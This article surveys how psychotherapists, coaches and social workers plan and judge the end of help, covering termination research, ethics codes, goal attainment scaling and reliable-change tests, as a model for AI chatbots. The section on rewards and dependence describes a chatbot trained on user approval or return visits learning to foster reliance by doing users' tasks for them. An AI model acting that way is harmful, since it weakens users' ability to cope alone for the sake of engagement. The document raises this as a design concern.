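# Graduation Goals: What Endings in Psychotherapy, Coaching and Social Work Offer as Models for AI Assistants

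## Endings in therapy, coaching and social work

Psychotherapists, coaches and social workers normally help a person for a limited time, and they plan for that person to manage without them. Practitioners sometimes describe this shared aim as "working oneself out of a job". Psychotherapists treat mental and emotional problems, mainly through conversation. Coaches help people reach personal or work goals. Social workers help people through hardship such as illness, family breakdown or the loss of a home, often by arranging services that others provide.

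People now bring chatbots many of the troubles they take to therapists, coaches and social workers. A chatbot answers at any hour, and nobody plans its last conversation with a user. The user may drift away or the company may withdraw the product, but neither happens because someone has judged that the user can now cope. A therapist's client, by contrast, may have a graduation goal, which is an aim, set in advance, that the client will manage a stated problem without the therapist. Developers who wanted to give a chatbot such a goal would first need to know how human practitioners handle endings and how well their methods work.

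### The treatment episode

A treatment episode is a course of help with a beginning and an end. It starts with an intake, where the practitioner and client work out what the problem is and whether this practitioner is the right person to help. They then agree on goals, and some practitioners write out possible outcomes for each client and later score progress against them. The two meet for a series of sessions, review how things are going, and stop. Some episodes include a follow-up measurement some time after the help has ended.

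Professionals call the ending phase termination. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, a systematic review of 67 empirical studies of individual therapy with adults, use the word for the sessions leading up to and including the last one. Barnett, Knapp and colleagues (2024), in *Key Issues and Recommendations for Ethical and Effective Endings in Psychotherapy*, describe its purpose as consolidating what the patient has gained and preparing the patient to move on.

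Courses of psychotherapy vary widely in length. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) advises therapists to make clear in the first contract whether the work is time-limited or open-ended. The setting often decides this. A counsellor in an employee assistance programme (counselling that an employer pays for) must follow the programme's terms, while a therapist in private practice can offer years of sessions. Open-ended work can still have fixed points. In the Australian Psychological Society's *How to manage the end of a therapeutic relationship*, clinical psychologist Catherine Hart recommends that client and psychologist review the client's achievements every six months and decide whether to continue. She also tells clients in her early sessions that the relationship will eventually end.

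A coaching engagement looks more like a project. According to *Expectations of ICF Coaches*, from the International Coaching Federation (ICF), it runs from an initial assessment through goal setting, regular sessions and progress tracking to an evaluation of outcomes. The agreement typically sets the goals, the number and frequency of sessions, the price and the cancellation terms. A sponsor, such as an employer, may also pay for or arrange the coaching, so three parties can have a view on when the work is finished. The ICF defines coaching partly as inspiring clients to maximise their potential, a goal with no obvious point of completion. There is also no illness to recover from, so in practice the agreed term and the particular goals have to determine when the coaching ends.

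Social work cases usually start with an assessment of the person's circumstances, continue with a plan and services the social worker provides or arranges, and close when the social worker withdraws. Institutions have more control over the ending than they do in therapy or coaching. A funding rule or a court order can close a case or keep it open against the client's wishes.

### How episodes end

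Researchers sort endings mainly by who decides. In a mutual ending, therapist and client agree to stop. In a unilateral ending, one side decides alone, usually the client, who leaves with little or no warning. In a forced ending, outside circumstances end the therapy, such as a therapist's illness or a clinic's loss of funding. A transfer occurs when a departing therapist hands the client over to a colleague, and many transfers are also forced endings. An ending is called "premature" when the client leaves before the agreed time, a category that overlaps heavily with unilateral endings.

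Therapists can also end therapy unilaterally, and clients resent it. BACP's list of complaints includes therapists ending the work abruptly, by text message or without involving the client in the decision. Hart describes a new client who had arrived for an appointment with a previous therapist and found the office closed and the furniture gone. *Time to Say Goodbye*, an article from the American Board of Professional Psychology, cites a 2023 study by Vybíral and colleagues in which clients felt worst about treatment when it ended prematurely, whether the therapist or an organisation ended it.

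Professional guidance treats the mutual ending as the model. It is far from the usual case. The individual studies in the review by Rabinowitz and colleagues give a rough picture:

- At a university service, Corning and Malofeeva found that 31% of clients ended by mutual agreement, 34.5% left prematurely and 34.5% stopped for outside reasons such as graduation.
- Pollak and colleagues found that therapist and client had negotiated only 27% of endings.
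- Gelman asked social work students about the endings they had met with: 93% reported forced ones, 35% endings that the client initiated and 24% natural ones. (The shares overlap, since one student sees several clients.) Student placements stop on a fixed date whatever the state of the case, which probably explains much of the first figure.
- Roe found that 40% of treatments ended on time, 37% early and 23% late. Satisfaction was lower in the early and the late groups.

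The last result shows that clients can stay too long as well as leave too soon. Nearly a quarter of this sample stayed too long.

Nor does a client who simply stops coming always represent a failure. Connell and colleagues found that clients who quit before the third session often lacked motivation, whereas those who left on their own later tended to do so once they had reached their goals or their symptoms had eased. Some of these people had, in effect, graduated without telling anyone. How often clients stop because they have reached their goals depends on whom one asks: across the studies, patients gave this reason in 40 to 53% of cases and therapists in 11.5 to 27%. (Oddly, Rabinowitz and colleagues then write that therapists cite goal achievement more strongly than patients do, which their own figures do not bear out.)

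Studies repeatedly link agreed endings to higher satisfaction and better outcomes, but they do not establish that the agreement caused these benefits. People who are getting better find it easier to agree that it is time to stop. Mutual endings are also associated with a strong working relationship between therapist and client, which could well explain part of the benefit. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not pool the results, because the methods differed too much, and they chose not to grade the quality of the studies. Their percentages are best read as a sign of how varied endings are.

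### The duty to end

The ethics codes for psychologists, social workers and coaches all address ending help that has stopped being useful, but they differ in how much they require.

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) requires US psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it (Standard 10.10). The Trust, which insures psychologists, quotes this standard in *Client Termination*. Only the first of these reasons indicates that therapy succeeded, so a count of endings alone would be a very poor measure of how clients are doing.

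The American Psychological Association adopted the code in 2002, amended it in 2010 and 2016, and is now rewriting it. Public comment on a draft closed in March 2025. The association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, still listed a session on the "current draft", so the 2017 text remains the one to use.

The National Association of Social Workers similarly tells American social workers that they should end services that are "no longer required or no longer serve the clients' needs or interests". This rule is section 1.16 in NASW-CA's *Termination*, from the association's California chapter, and section 1.17 in newer copies, such as the one in Social Work Test Prep's *Ethics & the Exam*. Some states have made it law. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Termination or interruption of services*, a social worker "shall" end services on these grounds,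 rather than "should", as in the association's code.

Besides the duty to end, practitioners have a conflicting duty not to abandon a client who still needs help. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* derives both from a fiduciary responsibility, meaning an obligation to act in the interest of someone who has entrusted their welfare to the practitioner. In practice, though, ending is riskier for the practitioner than continuing. NASW-CA warns social workers that a badly handled ending can lead to a lawsuit, a complaint to the licensing board or an ethics review. A practitioner who continues a pleasant but unnecessary arrangement for another year faces no such obvious danger, and in private practice earns fees from it. Australia's new code for psychologists, which the Health Professional Councils Authority's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists*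 (2026) dates to December 1, 2025, also emphasizes continuity. The Australian Psychological Society explains that psychologists who end a relationship must limit the harm to the client and help find another practitioner.

The coaching rule is softer, since it requires only a conversation. Under Standard 4.3 of the International Coaching Federation (ICF) code of April 2025, coaches should stay alert to a "shift in the value received" by the client, discuss it, and if appropriate explore changes or a different helper. The ICF's companion guide to the code, *Insights and Considerations for Ethics (ICE)* (2025), is stricter. It says coaches must set up a regular review of the coaching's value and must disengage if the value is no longer consistent. Clients may leave at any time and for any reason. The coach may offer a closing session to hear feedback, but may not press for one.

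Europe's coaches also have a newer text, EMCC Global's *Global Code of Ethics* (2025). Several coaching and mentoring bodies share the code, which reached its fourth version in December 2025 and has a separate section on "Beginnings and Endings".

Professional bodies disagree about what should happen when a client no longer needs help but wants to continue. Under the American psychologists' rule, the therapist ends the therapy. BACP tells therapists to watch for over-dependence and not to let clients think of therapy as permanent. It also allows them to challenge a client's reluctance to stop, but it leaves the final decision to the client out of respect for autonomy. Someone has to decide whether a contented client is still getting something worthwhile, and the therapist and the client may both be poor judges of this, for opposite reasons.

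### Whether therapy can be finished

All these duties presuppose that help can reach a point of completion, or at least a sensible stopping place. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, seems to have doubted this. Rabinowitz and colleagues, citing a later author, Goldberg, report that Freud did not believe in a completed, successful analysis and saw termination as an abrupt and negative end to work that could never be finished. Later analysts wrote about endings mostly in terms of loss, mourning and abandonment, and paid little attention to gratitude or pride, which recent studies have found in patients.

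Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) starts from the opposite assumption. It is a structured treatment that teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. CBT therapists discuss the ending at the start, ask patients to name their goals and estimate how long they will need, and remind them of the planned end during treatment. They warn that progress is uneven and that setbacks may follow the last session. Patients meanwhile learn skills and gain the confidence to use them, with the aim of becoming, in a common CBT phrase, their own "therapist". Sessions typically become less frequent before they end.

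Much of this dispute depends on how the problem is defined. Someone who panics on buses can learn to ride them, but if the problem is a person's whole inner life, there is always more to understand, and any stopping point will look arbitrary. The two traditions agree more about independence than about completeness. BACP notes that for some clients the work is about "internalising the therapist", so that they can manage without direct support. This is close to the CBT aim, though the client carries away a relationship as well as a set of techniques. A graduation goal requires only the modest claim that a person can come to handle a stated problem alone.

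### Rewards, reliance and dependence

A chatbot has no professional code, and its behaviour comes largely from training. In one common form of training, the developer gives each of the model's replies a number, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward is one kind of training target, which is any quantity or rule towards which training pushes a model's behaviour. A training target can also be a rubric (a list of criteria against which a person or another model marks the replies) or a constraint that rules out certain replies.

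Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every week to answer her manager's difficult emails. The chatbot could write the email for her, or it could ask to see her own draft and comment on it. The finished email saves her twenty minutes, and she may well prefer it if she rates the replies on the spot. A model rewarded for user approval would then learn to write the emails, because comments on her draft would score lower, even though they might have taught her to do without the chatbot. Return visits are an even worse target, because she would stop coming back once she learned to handle her manager alone, and that would count as a loss.

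All of this can happen even if the model has no goal of making her dependent. It isn't inevitable, because some users like to learn and would rate the comments higher, and people also return to a service because it is good. But neither approval nor return visits measure how well she manages alone, so any protection she has must come from somewhere else.

Reliance means using help, which is not a problem in itself. A man with failing sight who has a chatbot read his post aloud every morning has an excellent reason to continue. Dependence is reliance that persists without need, or that weakens the person's ability to cope without the help. The woman with the emails would be dependent if, after a year, she wrote worse replies by herself than she had at the start. Both might open the app every day, so frequency of use cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in whether the person still needs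 the help and in unaided functioning, which is how well the person handles the problem without the helper. A therapist can ask about the weeks between sessions and the months after the last one, whereas a chatbot's logs record only the occasions when the user turned to it.

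## Agreeing goals and an end date at the start

Practitioners usually agree with the client at the start what has to change and, often, when the work will stop. This gives a therapist something to compare the answer with when asking how a client coped between sessions. According to University of Northampton teaching material for social workers, a good ending starts at first contact. In the first meeting, social workers should help the person define what must change before the work can finish, and later reviews should check whether that point is getting closer.

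### Goals and length in the first sessions of therapy

Therapists record the results of these early talks in a treatment plan, which lists the problems, the goals, the methods and often an expected number of sessions. Client and therapist use the goals to decide what to pay attention to and, later, to judge progress. Clients seem to value taking part in this planning. The psychology paper *On Having a Goal* cites research in which clients were more satisfied with an assessment interview when it was clear and when they could help to plan the treatment. The therapists' satisfaction showed no such link, so a therapist may be satisfied with an interview in which the client had no part in the planning.

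Some clinics take a long time to set goals. Iovoli, Rieger and colleagues (2026), in *From Goals to Gains*, studied 645 patients who had CBT at a university clinic in Osnabrück, Germany. The first six to eight sessions there are a trial period, during which patients pick goals from a checklist and then work with their therapist to reword up to five of them to fit the patient's life. At the end of treatment, both rate the patient's progress towards these goals.

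Nearly all of these patients (620) chose at least one goal about symptoms or a specific problem, such as managing anxiety. 434 chose a goal about personal growth, 387 about better relationships, 230 about well-being, and 170 about existential matters, such as getting clearer about who they are. It is hard to use an existential goal to decide when to end, because nobody can say exactly when a person has become clear enough about who they are. Even so, the average rating at the end was almost as high for existential goals (1.82) as for symptom goals (1.96), on a scale from -3 to +3.

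Therapists had considerable influence on the choice. Differences between therapists accounted for about 43% of the variation in whether a patient chose any symptom goal, and about 40% after adjustment for patients' characteristics. These figures are imprecise because only 25 patients chose no symptom goal. A goal that a client thinks of as her own may depend a lot on which therapist she happened to see.

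Many clients never set a goal. *Goal consensus and task agreement as predictors of attendance and compliance*, a paper on adolescents, cites a study by Cairns and colleagues of 283 young Australians in community mental health services. Only 66% reported any goal-setting in their therapy. Those who set goals attended more sessions, which is encouraging for services worried about dropout but a more ambiguous sign of progress towards finishing.

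Outside CBT, therapists differ in how early they mention the ending. Among the studies Rabinowitz and colleagues reviewed, Gould found that half of therapists told patients about termination within the first three sessions, while Brill and Nahmani found that most trainees waited to mention it until four to eight weeks before the end. Trainees worry that patients will react badly, but they may be worrying too much. Harari and Waehler found no link between raising the subject in the first session and how clients saw their counsellor.

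A therapist can tell a client that therapy will end without setting a date. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Planning for Termination of Treatment*, a guide for clinicians, advises therapist and patient to choose the date of the last session together once the patient is ready. This way they don't have to guess the date on the first day, but treatment can go on for as long as they keep deciding that the patient isn't ready.

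### The coaching contract

Coaches more often fix the length in advance. Human Kinetics' *Build effective lifestyle wellness coaching agreements*, a textbook extract, describes coaching relationships as more likely to be time-limited than open-ended. It recommends that coach and client go through a written agreement in the first session, or that the coach send a draft before the second. The agreement should cover how and when the relationship might end, a benefit of signing one that the textbook considers often overlooked.

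Competency 3 in the International Coaching Federation's *2025 ICF Core Competencies* (2025) covers making clear agreements with the client and "relevant stakeholders", such as a paying employer, about the relationship, process, plans and goals.

Suppose a company pays for a newly promoted manager to have eight coaching sessions over four months. At the start, the manager, her boss and the coach meet and agree on three goals: she will delegate more, run shorter team meetings and handle difficult conversations with staff by herself. They also agree that her boss will hear about her attendance and her progress on the goals, but nothing she tells the coach in confidence. They will review the plan after session four, and session eight will be the last.

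In a three-way meeting, the manager may accept goals in front of her boss that she would never have chosen alone, and the boss may have a complaint about her that he hasn't mentioned. A careful coach will also ask her privately what she wants and resolve any conflict before the sessions begin. Otherwise, the manager and her boss may disagree about whether the coaching has finished.

At the mid-point review, the three of them can keep the plan, change the goals or stop early. The federation recently made this kind of review more explicit. According to Tandem Coach's *What's New in the 2025 ICF Core Competencies (2019 vs 2025)*, a new item has coaches revisit the agreement with the client "as needed" throughout the coaching. That wording leaves the timing to the coach, who may earn a fee for every extra session, so there is good reason to set the review date in the contract.

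In the closing session, the coach and the manager compare her progress with her goals and decide what she will keep doing alone, including any self-coaching habits she has learned. Under the International Coaching Federation's *Updated ICF Core Competencies* (2019), coaches were to agree measures of success with the client at the outset and to end the relationship in a way that "honors the experience".

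The eight sessions are a maximum. The International Coaching Federation's ethics guidance gives every party the right to end the coaching early, subject to the agreement, so the employer can stop it as well as the client. If the company cuts its training budget in month two, the manager has a forced ending, however well she was doing.

Europe's coaches have worked under a slightly different rule. An earlier version of their shared code, from EMCC Global (2024), gave the client the right to stop and required the coach to encourage the client or sponsor to stop if the coach believed that someone else would serve them better. Twelve organisations have signed the current version, the Global Code of Ethics (2025).

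### Goal attainment scaling

The manager's goals are still too vague to score, since "delegate more" could describe almost any improvement. Goal attainment scaling deals with this by having someone write down in advance what different degrees of success would look like for this particular person.

Kiresuk and Sherman devised the method in *Goal Attainment Scaling* (1968) for a county mental health centre in Minneapolis that saw about 4,000 patients a year. Evaluators usually gave every patient at such a centre the same tests, whatever had brought them in. Clinicians objected, and one complaint was "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", referring to a widely used personality test.

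Each goal gets its own scale of five levels. The outcome that seems most likely with treatment is 0, the worst that seems likely is -2 and the best is +2. Kiresuk and Sherman required precise descriptions for only two of the five levels, but they wanted events that a stranger could check. The manager and her coach might fill in all five like this:

| Level | Delegating | Team meetings | Difficult conversations |
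|---|---|---|---|
| -2 (worst likely) | Rewrites nearly all her team's reports | Overrun every week | Puts them all off |
| -1 (less than expected) | Rewrites about half | Overrun every other week | Holds them, but only after rehearsing with the coach |
| 0 (expected) | Rewrites one in five | Overrun once a month | Prepares alone for about half |
| +1 (more than expected) | Rewrites one in ten | Finish on time for a whole month | Prepares alone for nearly all |
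| +2 (best likely) | Rewrites none | Finish on time even when a colleague runs them | Prepares alone for all, and helps a colleague prepare |

The column on difficult conversations is a graduation goal because it describes what she can do without the coach. Kiresuk and Sherman's sample case includes a similar goal for a patient who was too dependent on his or her mother. The scale runs from a patient who lives at home and does nothing without the mother's approval to one who has an independent life and "chooses when to consult mother". Even in the best outcome, the patient can still ask for her advice without being dependent on her.

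A single number, T, then combines the goals:

T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the score on one goal, from -2 to +2.
- w is the weight of that goal, or how much it matters compared with the others.
- Σ means "add up over all the goals", so Σwx is every score multiplied by its weight, added together. Σw² is the sum of the squared weights, and (Σw)² is the square of their sum.
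- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the assumed average correlation between the goals: how far success on one tends to go with success on another. Kiresuk and Sherman thought that 0.3 would usually do.

If the manager finishes on +1 for delegating, 0 for meetings and +1 for difficult conversations, and each of the three goals has a weight of 1, then Σwx is 2, Σw² is 3 and (Σw)² is 9. With ρ at 0.3, the part under the square root is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8, and its root is about 2.19. T is 50 + 20/2.19, or about 59.

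The denominator makes scores comparable between clients with different numbers of goals. If the forecasts are sound, each x will average 0 over many clients, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1. The weighted total also averages 0, but its spread grows with the number of goals, and grows faster if the goals tend to succeed or fail together. Dividing by the square root corrects for this. Multiplying by 10 and adding 50 then gives a scale on which the average client scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. *Goal attainment scaling (GAS) in rehabilitation* (2009), a practical guide, describes T as normally distributed, which would put about two-thirds of clients between 40 and 60. The manager did almost one standard deviation better than forecast.

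The exact value of ρ makes little difference in a case like hers. In the Osnabrück sample, the correlations between ratings for different categories of goal ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, well above the usual 0.3. If ρ were 0.5, her T would drop only to about 58.

### Who writes the levels and who scores them

A bad forecast distorts the score far more. Suppose the coach had set every level one step too low, so that the same behaviour earned the manager +2, +1 and +2. Her T would be about 73, which would look like a spectacular success even though she was no better at her job.

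Kiresuk and Sherman anticipated this problem and separated the roles. A goal selector or a committee wrote the scales before the centre randomly assigned the patient to a therapist. Preferably the therapist never saw the goals, partly so that they would not neglect the rest of the patient's recovery. After a set interval, perhaps a year, a follow-up worker who had played no part in the treatment interviewed the patient and scored the result. If the selectors made the goals too easy, nearly all patients would succeed whichever therapist they had, and anyone who reviewed the figures would notice.

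With random assignment, easy goals would also raise scores equally for all the treatments, so comparisons between treatments would still be fair. Kiresuk and Sherman were more cautious about comparing T scores from one year to the next, or between programmes that set goals differently.

Ordinary coaching has hardly any of these protections. The coach and the manager, who would both like the coaching to have worked, write the levels and score them, and there is no comparison group. The same is true of much therapy. In Osnabrück, for example, patient and therapist choose the goals together and both rate the result.

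*Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs* still credits joint scale-writing with helping to separate out the patient's problems, structure the therapy and make its results clearer. It also warns that over-optimism about therapy can undermine the scores, and suggests checking them against outside measures. (Over-optimism would lower T, because the expected level would be too hard to reach.) Helping to write the scales is probably good for the client but bad for the measurement, so a practitioner who wants both client involvement and sound scores needs someone else to do the scoring.

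Scorers agree moderately well. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, lists a correlation of 0.73 between clients' scores and an interviewer's. The figures for other mental health studies on its list range from about 0.5 to 0.85. Correlations like these can hide a consistent bias, because the correlation would be perfect even if every client scored themselves exactly one point higher than the interviewer did.

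Some users skip the written levels and rate the client only as "better than expected" or "worse than expected". Krasny-Pacini objects in *Proposed criteria for appraising Goal Attainment Scales used as outcome measures* that converting such ratings into a T score misleads readers into thinking the measure is standardised. Even in careful work, the wording of the levels can cause trouble. Iovoli and colleagues describe the top of their scale in one place as "fully achieved" and in another as much more attained than expected. Their averages of nearly +2 could therefore mean that most goals were close to completion, or that patients did much better than expected, which would suggest that the goals were too easy.

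These ratings do reflect how patients are doing. Patients who came closer to their symptom goals had less distress on a standard symptom checklist after treatment, with a correlation of -0.45. But Iovoli and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which therapy looked considerably more effective when measured by individual goals than by symptom checklists. Perhaps personal goals capture what clients came for and checklists miss it, but easy goals or hopeful scorers would produce the same pattern.

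A starting score helps detect the simplest kind of inflation, which is setting every level too low. If the manager began at -1 on all three goals, her starting T was about 36, and she gained 23 points. If the coach had set each level one step too low, she would have started at 50 and ended at 73, but still gained 23. A starting score doesn't help if the coach sets the levels too close together, so that a trivial change earns a full point.

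### Does agreeing on goals improve the outcome?

Psychologists use the term "goal consensus" for agreement between client and therapist about what they are working towards. Tryon, Birch and Verkuilen (2018) pooled the research on it in *Meta-analyses of the relation of goal consensus and collaboration to psychotherapy outcome*. According to GoodTherapy, they found a correlation of 0.24 between goal consensus and outcome across 54 studies with 7,278 clients (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28). The correlation between outcome and collaboration, meaning how far client and therapist work together during treatment, was 0.29 across 53 studies.

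A correlation of 0.24 is modest and corresponds to about 6% of the variation in how well clients do. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 in 100 clients with above-average agreement would also have an above-average outcome, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. This is still respectable, since few single ingredients of therapy are much more strongly linked to outcome, and the narrow interval makes it unlikely that the link is due to chance.

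GoodTherapy concludes that consensus and collaboration improve the outcome, but the figures don't establish this. The influence could run the other way, because clients who feel better after a few sessions are more likely to say that they and the therapist want the same things. Research on the wider working relationship has found that symptom relief and a better relationship each contributed to the other over the first seven sessions. A third factor may also affect both agreement and outcome. Someone with a fear of flying can agree on a goal quickly and has a good chance of recovery, whereas someone whose marriage, job and health are all failing may struggle with both.

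To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some clients to therapy with careful goal-setting and others to therapy without it. Even a clear result would apply only to goals and not to end dates, because a therapist and client can agree entirely on a goal without knowing how long it will take to reach.

### Setting a time limit

Smith (1977), in *Planned Short-Term Treatment in a Mental Health Clinic*, traces deliberately short therapy to a reaction against Freudian methods, staff shortages in the Second World War and the drive in the 1960s to reach people who had no access to treatment. Smith also points out that most traditional therapy was already short, because clients left. When a short treatment was planned, the therapist at least knew which session would be the last.

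James Mann, an American psychiatrist, built a treatment around that knowledge. In *Time-Limited Psychotherapy* (1973) he offered patients twelve sessions and set the date of the last one at the start. Therapist and patient worked on one central issue, usually a painful feeling the patient had held about themselves for years. Mann expected patients to be hopeful at first, then disappointed as they realised how little time was left, and he devoted the final sessions to the separation. He believed people find it very hard to accept that time runs out, and that an extension would let patients avoid what they most needed to face.

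William Reid and Laura Epstein wanted a deadline for a more practical reason: it was meant to keep people working on what they could change. In their *Task-Centered Casework* (1972), a social worker and client pick two or three problems that the client wants to solve, agree on a limited number of meetings (usually six to twelve) and divide up the tasks. A tenant who is behind with the rent might promise to ring the housing office by Thursday, while the social worker finds out which benefits he can claim. They begin the next meeting by checking whether each of them has done their task.

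Reid already had some evidence that short-term help could be enough. In an earlier experiment, he and Ann Shyne had randomly assigned families at a New York agency to a service of up to eight interviews or to an open-ended one that could last eighteen months. The families given the short service did at least as well.

Michael Barkham and colleagues later compared eight sessions of therapy with sixteen for depression, in research based in Sheffield, England. In the main trial, which Shapiro, Barkham and colleagues published in 1994, 117 people completed eight or sixteen sessions of either CBT or a therapy centred on relationships. The longer course had no advantage overall, but people with severe depression improved substantially more with sixteen sessions. In a further analysis in 1996, Barkham and colleagues found that clients improved faster per session when they had only eight. A deadline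 may well help clients improve faster, but a limit that suits the average client can end therapy too soon for the people who are most ill.

Clients also seem less likely to drop out when they know the end date. *Effect of time-limited psychotherapy on patient dropout rates* (Sledge et al., 1990) compared three kinds of therapy at one community clinic. About a third of patients dropped out when the therapist set an end date at the start, compared with around two-thirds in brief therapy with no fixed date and about six in ten in long-term therapy. The high dropout rate in brief therapy with no fixed date suggests that the date made the difference, not just the short course. Swift and Greenberg (2012), who pooled 669 studies, also found higher dropout in treatments without a time limit.

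Part of this gap could come from how researchers count dropouts. Anyone who misses the last few sessions of a twelve-session course has dropped out, but in open-ended therapy somebody has to judge whether the client left too soon, and therapists often think so when clients believe they have finished. A short course also gives people fewer weeks to lose interest, move house or fall out with the therapist. The finding is encouraging, but setting an end date probably doesn't account for the full difference of thirty percentage points.

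### When the date arrives

Practitioners often extend treatment past the planned end date. In a study of treatment planning by Anne Fortune (1985), which Rabinowitz and colleagues summarise, this happened in 41% of cases. The reasons were unfinished goals, clients' mixed feelings about stopping, and clients getting worse again as the end approached. The decision to extend or stop depended mostly on whether the client had reached the goals, and less on caseloads and the relationship between therapist and client.

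Mann would have counted many of those extensions as failures, since his patients were supposed to face the ending rather than negotiate a later one. Reid and Epstein see an extension as less of a problem if it has a purpose and a new limit. Their view fits the Sheffield results better, since the severely depressed clients there gained so much from extra sessions. But reluctance to stop is a much weaker reason to continue than an unfinished goal, and a client who gets worse in the final weeks may be reacting to the ending itself. Extending for that reason will probably lead to the same problem at the next end date.

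NASW California advises against ending treatment with a client who is in crisis, and prefers to postpone the ending until arrangements to deal with the crisis are in place. An end date is therefore best treated as a default that either the practitioner or the client can change for a stated reason. It still makes them decide on a particular day whether to continue, which may never happen in open-ended therapy.

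In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) are concerned about users who suddenly lose a mental health chatbot because a grant runs out or a company changes the software. They recommend that designers prepare for this before the first conversation and, where possible, give advance notice and withdraw the chatbot gradually. They do not want a fixed end date for everyone. They suggest that some form of continuing access may serve users better than even the best-planned complete ending, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that planning the ending from the start makes these tools more effective.

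## Judging when a client no longer needs help

An end date makes therapist and client decide whether to continue, but they still need a basis for the decision. Most seem to settle it by talking. Rabinowitz and colleagues found plenty of theory about the right criteria for ending therapy but very little research on how therapists apply them. In one of the few studies, Råbu, Haavind and colleagues found that therapists and clients had no criteria fixed beforehand. They reached the ending through discussion, often tried a temporary break first, and talked about whether the client could come back. Both said that emotions had influenced the decision, including some they had not discussed with each other.

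A conversation can cover things that a questionnaire doesn't, such as a new job or a divorce. But the therapist or the client may want to continue for reasons unrelated to the client's need for help, and a client who is tired of therapy may exaggerate how well she is doing. Both can check their impressions against questionnaire scores.

### Has the client really changed?

To judge whether a client still needs help, psychologists mostly use a method from Jacobson and Truax's *Clinical Significance* (1991). Researchers at the time judged therapies by comparing the average change in two groups, and Jacobson and Truax pointed out that a large statistical effect can be trivial for the people concerned. In their example, patients in an obesity treatment lose two pounds on average and an untreated group loses nothing. If people within each group vary little, the effect size is large, but nobody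 looks thinner. Jacobson and Truax wanted to know what had happened to each client.

They began with reliable change, which is a change in a score too large to put down to measurement error. People's answers vary a little from one sitting to the next even when nothing in their lives has changed, so a small improvement may mean nothing. The test divides the client's change by the amount of change that error alone typically produces:

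RC = (post − pre) / S_diff

S_diff = √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The terms are as follows:

- Pre and post are the client's scores before and after therapy.
- SD is the standard deviation of the scores.
- Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the differences between people's scores that is real and not noise.
- S_diff is the typical size of the gap between two scores from a person who has not changed.

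SD × √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in a single score. The client has two scores, each with its own error, and the variances (the squares of the typical errors) add up. The error variance of the difference is therefore twice that of one score, so its typical error is √2 times as large. If the client had not changed, RC would fall outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 only about 5% of the time, so Jacobson and Truax count a change as reliable when RC is outside that range.

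In their worked example, the SD is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so S_diff is 1.41 × 7.5 × 0.447 = 4.74. A client who goes from 32.5 to 47.5, on a scale where higher is better, has an RC of 15/4.74 = 3.16, well past 1.96.

The result depends on which reliability figure is used. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a short distress questionnaire in stroke patients, points out that researchers disagree about which to choose. Some use a measure of how well the items agree with one another on a single occasion, and others use a measure of how well scores from two sittings agree. With a reliability of 0.90 instead of 0.80, the client above would need to gain 6.6 points rather than 9.3 to count as reliably changed.

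A reliable change also doesn't prove that the therapy caused it. People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better two months later anyway.

### Has the client left the clinical range?

A client can improve a great deal and still be very unwell, so Jacobson and Truax added a test of where the client ends up. They looked for a score that separates people with the problem from people without it, and offered three ways to find one:

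- Cut-off a lies two standard deviations better than the average person with the problem.
- Cut-off b lies two standard deviations worse than the average person without it.
- Cut-off c lies between the two averages, at the point where a score is equally typical of either group.

In their example, people with the problem average 40 and people without it average 60, with an SD of 7.5 in both groups. That puts cut-off a at 55, b at 45 and c at 50. (If the SDs differ, c moves towards the mean of the group with the smaller SD: c = (s₀M₁ + s₁M₀)/(s₀ + s₁), where M₁ and s₁ are the mean and SD of people with the problem, and M₀ and s₀ those of people without it.) The client who finished on 47.5 has therefore recovered by cut-off b, but not by a or c.

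Jacobson and Truax preferred c where the two groups overlap and good data exist for both, but they chose a for couples in marital therapy. On a scale of marital satisfaction, b came out at 79.4, c at 96.5 and a at 105.2. The "normal" sample included unhappily married people, which made c too easy to reach. A couple scoring 100 would count as recovered under c but still distressed under a.

Where the groups overlap, someone who starts just short of the cut-off can cross it with a change of two points. Jacobson and Truax therefore required clients to pass both tests. Researchers call passing both "reliable and clinically significant change", or often just "recovery".

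### The tests on a depression questionnaire

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, applies both tests to its patients. It measures depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often the person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and higher totals mean worse symptoms. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), last updated in March 2024, counts a score of 10 or more as a clinical case and a change of 6 or more as reliable.

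Suppose three people finish treatment with these scores:

| Patient | Start | End | Fell by 6 or more? | Now below 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postman | 17 | 8 | Yes, by 9 | Yes |
| Nurse | 22 | 13 | Yes, by 9 | No |
| Student | 11 | 9 | No, by 2 | Yes |

The postman passes both tests. A threshold of 6 implies an S_diff of about 3, since 1.96 × 3 is about 5.9. His score fell by 9 points, so his RC is roughly −9/3 = −3. The negative sign indicates improvement because lower scores are better here.

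The nurse has improved by as much as the postman, but she is still in the clinical range. The next step depends on her recent scores. NHS England advises services to agree an initial number of sessions, hold a review, and continue if the patient has not recovered and there is reason to expect more progress from the same treatment or another one. If her score has been falling by a point a week, she should probably continue with the same treatment. If it has been stuck at 13 since the fifth session, more of that treatment is unlikely to help.

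The student has crossed the recovery cutoff without a reliable change. The service would count this as recovery but not as "reliable recovery", which requires both.

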